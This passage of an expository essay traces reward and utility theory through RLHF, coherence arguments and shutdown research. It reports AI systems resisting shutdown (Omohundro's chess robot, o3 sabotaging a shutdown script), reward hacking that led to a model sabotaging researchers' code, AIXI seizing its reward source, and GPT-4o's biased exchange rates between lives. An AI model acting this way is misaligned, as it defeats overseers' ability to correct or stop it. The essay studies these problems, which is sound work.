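Another of their examples is a robot that behaves well everywhere it goes but would do the wrong thing in a room it never enters. No reward can penalise the robot for what it would do there. Bowling and colleagues reply that the robot's histories are the same whatever it would do in that room, so by their definition it achieves a goal equally well either way. Alice might reasonably care what the robot would do in a fire that never happens, but if she thinks there is any chance of a fire, some of the possible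 histories will include one, and a reward can then depend on what the robot does in it.

### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton suggested that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce most of the abilities that researchers associate with intelligence. A squirrel, for example, has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its food to keep itself fed, so a single objective may call for all these skills. This conjecture about what learning produces is bolder than the reward hypothesis, which concerns only which goals a reward can represent and could be true even if no agent ever learned to achieve them.

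Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective. A self-driving taxi, for example, has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Silver and his co-authors would combine these in a weighted sum, but then the designer must choose the weights before training, and the agent can't tell from the total which objective it is failing at.

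Some goals resist any weighting. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that on average no more than ten a day are late. Plan A delivers 100 parcels with 10 late, plan B 120 with 14 late, and plan C 90 with 2 late. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now let a coin toss decide each morning between one of these plans and C:

| Coin toss between | Average parcels | Average late |
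|---|---|---|
| A and C | 95 | 6 |
| B and C | 105 | 8 |

Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers the toss that includes B. This reverses its earlier preference and breaks the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the hypothesis. If a regulator fines the firm for its yearly average, the firm has a good reason to have such a goal, so the axiom isn't an obvious requirement here.

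With several rewards, a designer can impose separate requirements. For example, a designer could express Alice's two-room task by counting window checks and door checks separately and requiring some of each on every round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies don't involve chance. But when two policies each do better on a different reward, someone still has to choose between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. Adding a memory won't help with these goals, because they lack a preference between their parts.

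### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described the limiting case of a reward-maximising agent, which he called AIXI. Unlike the can-collecting robot, which knows the probabilities in its environment, AIXI starts by considering every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. As evidence arrives, AIXI discards the programs that don't fit. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

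No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. It is also an imperfect standard, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI so sure that departing from an arbitrary routine will lead to disaster that it never tries anything else. AIXI also maximises the number it receives, whatever the designer meant that number to measure. It would take over the device that supplies its rewards if it expected more reward from doing so.

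### Turning choices into rewards

Few people could write down a reward function for a helpful answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Psychologists had worked out how to get numbers from such comparisons long before language models existed. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone suggested that a person's impression of a thing varies around a fixed value from one occasion to the next. When two things have close values, the person will sometimes choose the one with the lower value, so the proportion of times each is chosen measures the gap between them. Thurstone used the method to scale how serious students thought various crimes were, without asking them for numbers.

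In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry analysed comparisons with a simpler formula, which in modern notation is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the utilities are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the chance of choosing A is about 73 per cent, rising to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. This is a random utility model, a type economists have used since the 1970s to predict, for instance, how many commuters will take a new train.

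The unit of these utilities comes from how consistently people choose, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from the gambles people would accept. Nearly everyone would choose £2 over £1 every time, so the fitted gap would be very large, although the extra pound matters very little. A spelling mistake that every reader notices could produce a larger gap than a serious reasoning error that only half of them notice.

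In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score r, so that its scores made those rankings as probable as possible under Bradley and Terry's formula.

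The language model then trained against these scores. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

r(answer) − β·log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)]

where π₀(answer) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, π(answer) is the new model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original. The best solution makes π(answer) proportional to

π₀(answer)·e^(r(answer)/β)

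Suppose the original model gives a good answer with probability 0.2 and a worse one with probability 0.8, and the good answer scores 1 point higher. If β is 1, training raises the good answer's probability to 0.40. The probability rises to 0.65 if β is 0.5, and above 0.99 if β is 0.1.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those that people compared. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised answers to score highly on them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

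In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the difference between two answers' rewards in terms of π and π₀, so the method adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. It still assumes that people's comparisons follow Bradley and Terry's formula.

### When the raters disagree

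The formula treats disagreement as noise around one set of utilities. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time in 2022. This could happen if they all had the same preferences but each picked the better answer only 84 per cent of the time, or if 84 per cent of them always preferred one kind of answer and the rest always preferred the other. The two cases look identical in data with one judgement per comparison and no record of who made it.

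A division of this kind can lead training to the wrong answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people mildly prefer A, with a gap of 1, and the others strongly prefer B, with a gap of 5. The mild group chooses A 73 per cent of the time and the strong group almost never does, so A wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, in favour of B. (This average treats the two groups' units as equal, which needs its own justification, as it did for Ann and Bob.)

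In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculated how bad this can get by comparing the average utility of the best possible policy with that of the policy that training produces. For the standard methods, with the usual penalty, the ratio of the first to the second has no upper limit in the worst case, though it may be much smaller on typical data.

Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose people compare three answers equally often, and a modeller fits Bradley and Terry's formula to the results:

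| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 80% | 60% |

The fitted model gives B and C equal rewards and A a lower one, so it predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most actually prefer A to B. No set of rewards could match all three majorities, because numbers can't represent a circular ranking. In 2025 Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved that, if people's rankings vary at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Some answers are plainly bad, so real rankings are not random, and cycles should be less common among the answers that people actually compare.

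In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a repair that learns the shares themselves instead of rewards. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's coin game. In this example, without the penalty, that policy gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. It wins exactly half the comparisons against any single answer. Gölz and his co-authors found that this approach has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

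In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggested another repair, which keeps the rewards but has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range shows the designer that people disagree about the answer, though it doesn't settle whose preference should count.

### The training signal and the learned aim

Even with a perfect reward function, the trained system might not pursue what the function measures. Sutton and Barto write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". That fairly describes the purpose of training, but the procedure itself only changes the agent's behaviour. In a common method, the agent tries some actions, and a program makes them more probable if the total reward was high and less probable if it was low. Alan Turing sketched a similar design in 1948, in which a machine made tentative random choices that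 a "pleasure" signal made permanent and a "pain" signal cancelled. Such a machine can learn without representing pleasure as a goal.

Alex Turner made this argument about modern systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A language model usually receives no reward once people are using it, so whatever it pursues then must come from what it learned in training. A system could still come to aim at reward. If it could predict how its trainers would score it, it might do well in training by aiming at the score, and training would reinforce that aim too.

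Designers also deliberately use rewards that differ from their goals. Abel and colleagues distinguish rewards that define a task from rewards that guide the agent towards completing it. Guiding rewards can lead the agent astray. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them but lose the game. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add guiding rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a score Φ and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward, so the agent loses what it gained earlier if it moves back to a lower-scoring state. If a high battery scores 5 and a low one 0, the can-collecting robot gets a bonus of 0.8 × 5 = 4 for recharging. Both states then have a value of 20, and the best policy is still to search and recharge as before.

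Different rewards can thus train the same behaviour, and agents trained on the same reward can later behave differently. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump gaps and avoid enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same rewards during training, so those rewards did not favour the aim its designers intended.

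Language models can generalise in a similar way from rewards that a program calculates, such as the number of tests their code passes. For *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded, including trying to sabotage the researchers' own code. In another version, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and received the same kind of reward for it, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

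## 2008–2026: Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

A reward does not determine what a trained system will pursue. Some researchers have argued that the form of a machine's aims is easier to predict than their content, because any sufficiently capable machine will pursue its aims, whatever they are, by maximising expected utility. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made this argument in a paper on what he called the basic drives of AI systems.

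Suppose a program can rewrite its own code. An improvement will benefit it for as long as it runs, so it has a strong reason to look for faults, including faults in its own preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk in Memphis, Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. They will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without improving their situation by their own standards. Competition and natural selection tend to weed out such faults, but only the ones that somebody is exploiting at the moment. A self-improving machine can search for all of them and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro thinks that, in the limit, it will behave like the rational agent of economics.

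He concluded from this that a chess robot that maximises the number of games it wins would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. It would protect its utility function, because a later version with a different aim would win fewer games. It would also try to acquire computers and energy, whoever they belong to.

Omohundro based the first step on the expected utility theorem, which he took to imply that any agent must act as if maximising expected utility or be open to exploitation. But the theorem, proved by von Neumann and Morgenstern, covers only agents whose preferences meet four conditions. It does not establish what happens to an agent that breaks one. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that such an agent can be exploited.

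### Mr S. and the three jobs

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of RAND. A department head offers Mr S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S. prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank.

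Mr S. pays the department head $25 to exchange the assistant professor's job for the associate professor's, and another $25 to exchange that for the full professor's. The department head then remembers that Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange that too. A third $25 payment would leave Mr S. with the job he started with and $75 less.

This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose Mr S. knows that there will be exactly three offers. He can foresee that he would accept the third, so accepting the second would mean paying to end up as an assistant professor again. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and remains an associate professor, having paid $25 for a job he prefers to the one he had.

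Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a trap that catches people because they look ahead. In a version with the same jobs, Mr S. is now a full professor and knows that he will get up to three offers. The department head first offers to leave him alone for $25. If he refuses, he can become an associate professor for free, and if he refuses that, an assistant professor, also for free. If he refuses all three, he keeps his present job and pays nothing.

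At the last offer he would choose to be an assistant professor. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between associate and assistant, and he would choose associate. So if he refuses to pay now, he will become an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $25 less, so he pays for a job he could have kept for free. Gustafsson also shows how to repeat the scheme until the victim pays more than a million dollars.

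Mr S. could object that he hates being a full professor who has needlessly paid $25, and that this is a different outcome from being a full professor with $25 less. This is the familiar move of redescribing the options. Much as Broome did, Gustafsson allows it only when it is rational to care about the difference between the outcomes, and he denies that it is rational here.

### Yudkowsky's switch

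Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, extended the argument to choices under risk in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He considers people who make choices like Allais's. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. But when both chances of winning are halved, they prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million to the 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

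Yudkowsky shows such a person a switch, which is set to A. He will toss a coin, and on heads the person gets nothing. On tails they get the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move the switch back to A. They would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

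Here too, someone who looks ahead and realises that they would move the switch back will leave it at A and keep their pennies, but then they can't get the gamble they preferred at the start. Buchak and her critics had already disagreed about whether that counts as a defect.

In Yudkowsky's best example, which needs no trickster, a hospital administrator has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives for less money. If no change to his spending would save more lives, then some price per life separates the projects he funded from those he rejected, setting aside projects too large for what is left of the budget. He may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repugnant, but an observer can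 describe his choices with one.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI is more careful than Omohundro's. He argues that if people can't catch a powerful machine wasting things it wants, it will look to them at least roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. He says his examples are not proofs and points to Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but that theorem assumes the use of expectations.

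### A utility function for every twitch

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot twitches at each step and 0 to every other history. The robot now maximises expected utility perfectly. The same recipe works for any rule of behaviour π:

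u(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the highest utility possible. Even Mr S. can be a maximiser, if he values spending a morning being promoted in a circle. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes a similar point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), with the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly away and come home again, even though the passenger wanted the trip.

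So the claim that an advanced AI will maximise expected utility predicts nothing about what it will do unless we also restrict what its utility can depend on. Afriat's test could catch an inconsistent shopper because it assumed the shopper cared only about what was in the basket, and the hospital argument works because the administrator cares only about lives. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because its utility depends on how many games it wins. If its utility depended instead on making legal moves whenever someone asked, it might have no reason to resist.

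In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Grace accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals, which the comment tries to supply. Grace argues that an agent usually starts with some preferences, perhaps about jobs or parcels, and not with a utility function over histories that somebody made up afterwards to fit its behaviour. If those preferences conflict, the agent can do better by its own standards by making them consistent. Coherence would then be a pressure on agents rather than a description that every agent already fits.

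The pressure applies only to agents with preferences that their own choices could frustrate, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes. It also doesn't determine which preferences an agent should change. Mr S. can break his circle by changing any one of his three preferences, and a money pump gives him no reason to change one rather than another. And if he never meets a corrupt department head, removing the circle may not be worth the effort.

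The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument as a way of predicting what AI will do. According to a summary by Riley Harris, the prediction needs three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. Bales rejects all three. Shah's twitching robot refutes the third claim unless we know something about the utility function. Most of the later debate has been about the second claim.

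### An agent that can't decide

Unlike Mr S., who has too many preferences, some agents have too few. Suppose a lawyer can't say whether she would rather be a musician. Call her current job A, the same job paying £100 a year less A−, and the musician's job B. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B.

She is not indifferent between the two jobs. If she thought them equally good, losing £100 would make the lawyer's job worse than the musician's, but she is too unsure how to compare the two careers for £100 to settle it. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

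Someone offers to swap A for B, and she has no reason to refuse. Later, someone offers to swap B for A−, and again she has no reason to refuse. If she accepts both, she ends up in her original job, earning £100 a year less.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that she can easily avoid this. His paper *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quotes AI researchers who say that an agent must either behave like an expected-utility maximiser or waste resources, and denies that any theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both assume completeness, so a separate argument is needed to show that agents without complete preferences will lose out. Thornley blocks the obvious argument with a rule that an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the woman has given up A for B, the rule forbids A−, so she keeps B. She can follow the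 rule without ever deciding which career is better, as long as she remembers what she has turned down. In 2023 Sami Petersen formalised such a rule and proved that an agent which uses it and knows all the choices ahead will never follow a plan that is worse than another by its own preferences.

Gustafsson thinks the rule is irrational. Once the woman is a musician, A is gone, and it shouldn't matter to her that she could once have kept it. Letting it influence her would be like finishing a bad meal because she has paid for it. If only the options still open to her matter, then A− is as acceptable as B. Gustafsson agrees that she can still protect herself by refusing the first swap, since it might lead to A− and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. But he has a more elaborate trap for someone this cautious. She is still a lawyer, and knows that she will get these offers in order:

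| | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Lawyer, £100 less | Second offer |
| Second offer | Lawyer, £200 less | Third offer |
| Third offer | Musician | Last choice |
| Last choice | Musician, £100 less | Lawyer, at full pay |

At the last choice she might go either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her as a musician with £100 less, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to being a musician at full pay, so she would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between being a lawyer with £200 less and being a musician at full pay, and again she might go either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her as a lawyer with £200 less, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to being a lawyer with £100 less, so she accepts it, although she could have kept her job at full pay by refusing all the offers.

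Thornley's rule also protects her here. If she reaches the last choice, she has already turned down the musician's job at full pay, so she won't take it for £100 less. She will also refuse to lose £200 after refusing to lose £100. Whatever she does after the first offer, she ends up as a lawyer or a musician at full pay, so she can safely refuse to pay.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a rational agent may take account of options that no longer exist. Gustafsson has a reasonable case that it may not. But the question for AI is whether a capable machine could have incomplete preferences without losing things it wants. A machine that follows Thornley's rule can, whatever philosophers think of its reasons. Even Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend only completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

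### The committee that makes a deal

An agent with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee whose members each have a veto. The AI researcher John Wentworth used this comparison in *Why Subagents?* (2019) to show that such an agent can be stable. For example, a woman's committee might have one member who loves the law and another who loves music, and she would change jobs only if neither objected.

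In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee would want to reform itself. For example, two partners run a firm and each can veto any deal. They expect one of two offers, with equal probability. The first offer would bring one partner 10 units of utility and cost the other 1, and the second offer would do the reverse. If they use their vetoes, they will refuse whichever comes, and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect

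½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5

Both partners prefer the agreement. A firm that keeps it will accept any offer that raises the sum of the partners' utilities, so it now has a utility function and complete preferences. The geometry is the same as in Wald's theorem, where every admissible rule is best for some set of weights.

Thornley's rule stops an agent from ending up with something worse than what it gave up, but it doesn't prevent losses like the partners', which come from refusing good deals. To avoid such losses, the partners have to plan for both offers together, and an agent that does so will act on those offers as though its preferences were complete.

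It is unclear how far this goes. The partners must know roughly which offers to expect and be able to bind themselves, because once an offer arrives one of them will want to back out. The calculation also assumes that each partner has exact utilities. The woman may not know how to compare the two lives, rather than containing a lawyer and a musician who each have definite views about every gamble. Wentworth and Lorell have found a reason why a far-sighted agent might fill in its missing preferences, but they have not proved that it must.

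### The off switch

Designers' main worry in this debate is Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off because that would lower its expected utility. In Russell and Norvig's replacement for the standard model, the machine still maximises but is uncertain about what people want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when this uncertainty would lead a machine to let people switch it off.

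Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner being glad, which is worth 10 units of utility, and 0.4 to the owner being horrified, which is worth −10. The robot's only goal is the owner's good. It can throw out the papers at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving the owner a chance to switch it off.

| | Owner would be glad (0.6) | Owner would be horrified (0.4) | Expected utility |
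|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the owner always decides correctly, the robot does best to wait. The owner's decision is free information, worth 4 units to the robot, and Good's theorem guarantees that free information never has negative value. The robot leaves the switch alone so that it can get this information before acting, just as the oil driller wanted a seismic test before drilling.

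Owners make mistakes, though. Let p be the robot's probability that the owner would be glad, and e the chance that the owner makes the wrong decision in either case. Waiting is then worth 10p − 10e, and acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). So when acting looks better than doing nothing, the robot should wait only if

e < 1 − p

that is, if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. With p at 0.6, it will put up with an owner who makes the wrong decision up to 40 per cent of the time. If it learns more about the owner and p rises to 0.98, it will ignore anyone who is wrong more than 2 per cent of the time.

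This is fine if the robot's 0.98 is justified, since the owner is then better off when it acts. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong with the machine, including its estimate of p. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a mistake in the machine's model of its owner's utility can remove its reason to obey. A robot that is wrongly certain the papers are rubbish expects no benefit from asking. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that once a machine has learned all it expects to learn from people, it will maximise its best estimate of their utility, and if that estimate is bad, their protests will no longer change it.

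The robot may also know things that the owner doesn't. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues analysed a version of the game in which each side sees only part of the situation. They found that even with a perfectly rational owner, the robot's best policy is sometimes to avoid the switch. If only the robot has read the papers, the owner may reason correctly and still make the wrong decision about them.

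### No preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes to use incomplete preferences for the same purpose. A delivery robot that has no preference between stopping today after 3 deliveries and stopping tomorrow after 10 can prefer 11 deliveries tomorrow to 10 without preferring either of them to 3 today. Making the robot indifferent between 3 today and 10 tomorrow would not achieve this, because one more delivery would be enough to end the indifference, as £100 was in the lawyer's case. If the robot's preferences were complete and transitive, it would have to prefer 11 tomorrow to 3 today, and it would resist being stopped today if it could get 11 by doing so.

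Thornley's condition is that the agent should have preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time. In 2025 he argued that an agent which meets this condition, along with some others, will ignore the probabilities of the different lengths and compare its options length by length. Suppose the robot can block its shutdown button, at a cost of one delivery:

| | Stops early | Stops late | Expected deliveries |
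|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 deliveries (probability 0.5) | 10 deliveries (probability 0.5) | 6.5 |
| Block the button | 2 deliveries (probability 0.1) | 9 deliveries (probability 0.9) | 8.3 |

A robot that maximises expected deliveries will block the button. Thornley's robot compares 3 deliveries with 2, and 10 with 9. Blocking the button leads to fewer deliveries in both cases, so the robot leaves it alone. It still has a reason to make as many deliveries as it can in whatever time it gets.

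To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward in 2024 that shrinks each time an agent repeats the same length of run. In a simplified version, the reward for good work is 1 the first time the agent chooses a given length and halves with each repetition. Four long runs earn 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875, while two long and two short ones earn 3. The agent can't tell how its earlier runs ended, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and work well either way. The team tested this on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid with a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and still collected coins effectively. By 2026 the method had also produced promising results with neural-network agents and a language model, which kept to this pattern in test situations outside their training.

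These tests are small, and the disposition they test would matter most in much more capable systems. Choosing at random between a long and a short run on a grid also differs from refusing to give anything up to keep running longer. The robot might still mislead people or work around them, because human opposition can reduce the number of deliveries in a run of any length. And if Wentworth and Lorell are right, a far-sighted agent may fill in the gaps in its preferences that make it safe, so training would have to prevent this.

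The problem is no longer only theoretical. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down if a shutdown script ran. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script. It could have been protecting its future to maximise expected utility, but it could equally have learned to get round obstacles because training on hard problems rewarded doing so. The second explanation doesn't require a utility function.

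### Are preferences the right target?

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues want machines to serve people's preferences, while Thornley wants to shape the machines' own preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that alignment research relies too heavily on preferences. They reject the assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational machine must maximise expected utility, and that a machine is aligned if it satisfies the preferences of its user or some aggregate of everyone's.

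They object to the first assumption because people usually work out what they prefer from their values and reasons, often only when someone asks. A record that someone chose one answer over another doesn't show whether they found it kinder, more accurate or just shorter. Some values may also not be comparable on one scale, and a utility function would then give them relative weights that the person never had. On the second assumption, they agree with Thornley and treat expected utility as one possible design among several.

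Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors would instead align a machine with standards that fit its role, such as those for a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate the standards. Suppose the owner of a courier company would prefer its dispatch program to send drivers out without breaks. A program that serves the owner's preferences should do so unless someone stops it. One that adds up everyone's preferences has to weigh drivers' breaks against late parcels. A human dispatcher would usually do neither, because people already have some idea of what a dispatcher may ask of a driver.

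A defender of utility could reply that role standards are just more things to put in the function, with a large penalty for skipping a break. By Shah's argument, any standard can be written as a utility function over histories, so doing this adds nothing, and somebody still has to decide what the standard is. Conflicts between standards are a harder problem for the proposal. Standards are often vague, and when honouring one driver's break means a hospital gets its blood late, the dispatcher has to weigh the break against the delivery. People can do this without a complete set of exchange rates, but a company that wants its program to do it thousands of times a day, and to treat similar cases alike, will need to write down something much like a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors can accept this, because they allow utility functions as tools for particular tasks while objecting to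 treating one as the definition of what a person or a society wants.

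## 2023–2026: Do language models have utility functions?

Developers train a language model on text and then on rewards, without writing in a table of utilities, so researchers who want to know its preferences have to infer them from its answers. The first to try this treated chatbots as consumers or gamblers. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT to divide budgets between gambles, between earlier and later payments, between itself and someone else, and between foods. They then checked its choices for consistency, much as Afriat's test checks a shopper's. The chatbot scored higher than human subjects, but its score dropped when the researchers presented the same problems in different words. In 2024 Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo fitted standard economic models of risk, delay and fairness to the choices of several language models. The language models behaved neither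 like typical people nor like the ideal agent of economics, and most were inconsistent from one setting to another.

Those models are now obsolete, and the tests covered only a few kinds of choice. They showed that a chatbot could divide a budget sensibly, but not that it had a single ranking of everything from kayaks to asteroid strikes, which is a much larger claim.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

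Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 language models have utility functions. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes (a later study that reuses the list counts 510), such as "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each prompt gave two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. The model could answer only with a letter. The team repeated most prompts ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, a program picked which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes it had seldom compared and whose utilities looked close.

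The models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the team fitted a random utility model of the kind Thurstone proposed. Each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, it should do so only 69 per cent of the time.

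A formula with two free numbers for every outcome will fit many sets of answers, so the team tested it on comparisons they had not used to fit it. Its predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The team also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce them in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent.

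Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the models valued a lottery at its expected utility. They included lotteries in the comparisons, so each lottery had its own fitted utility. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. Some lotteries had no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For both kinds of lottery, the average gap between fitted and expected utility was smaller in more capable models.

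This test is harder to pass than it looks, because a random utility model's scale need not match von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But a small average error doesn't rule out choices like Allais's, because those involve only a few combinations of probabilities.

Other results supported the same conclusion. In 20 situations, the team compared a model's utility for each starting point, such as working hard, with a value calculated from the possible endings, such as a promotion, and their probabilities. The two matched more closely in more capable models. The match was much worse when the team used unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making a promotion less likely. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The team could also predict a large model's fitted utilities from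 its internal activity almost as well as from its answers. This shows that the model contains the relevant information, but not that it uses the information to choose.

One result doesn't fit the idea that models become more like ideal economic agents as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. In more capable models, a hyperbolic curve fit the discounting better and an exponential curve fit it worse. Hyperbolic discounting, the pattern behind the change of mind over the £110, violates Koopmans's stationarity condition.

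### Ten lives for one

The paper attracted most attention for the content of its rankings. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly.

No single answer contains an exchange rate. The team fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each group,

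u(N) = a·ln N + b

and looked for the numbers at which two groups' curves reach the same height. If both groups have the same a, one life in the second group is worth e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) lives in the first. When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b. When a is 0.25, a gap of 0.58 is enough.

Suppose a model has the smaller a, and each outcome's variance is 0.5. It would choose one Japanese life over one American life 72 per cent of the time, which is a real but not overwhelming bias. It would also choose ten American lives over one American life only 72 per cent of the time. An exchange rate as shocking as ten to one can therefore come from either a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to the number of lives.

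Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that a machine will protect its utility function, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it isn't evidence of models resisting change. The larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.
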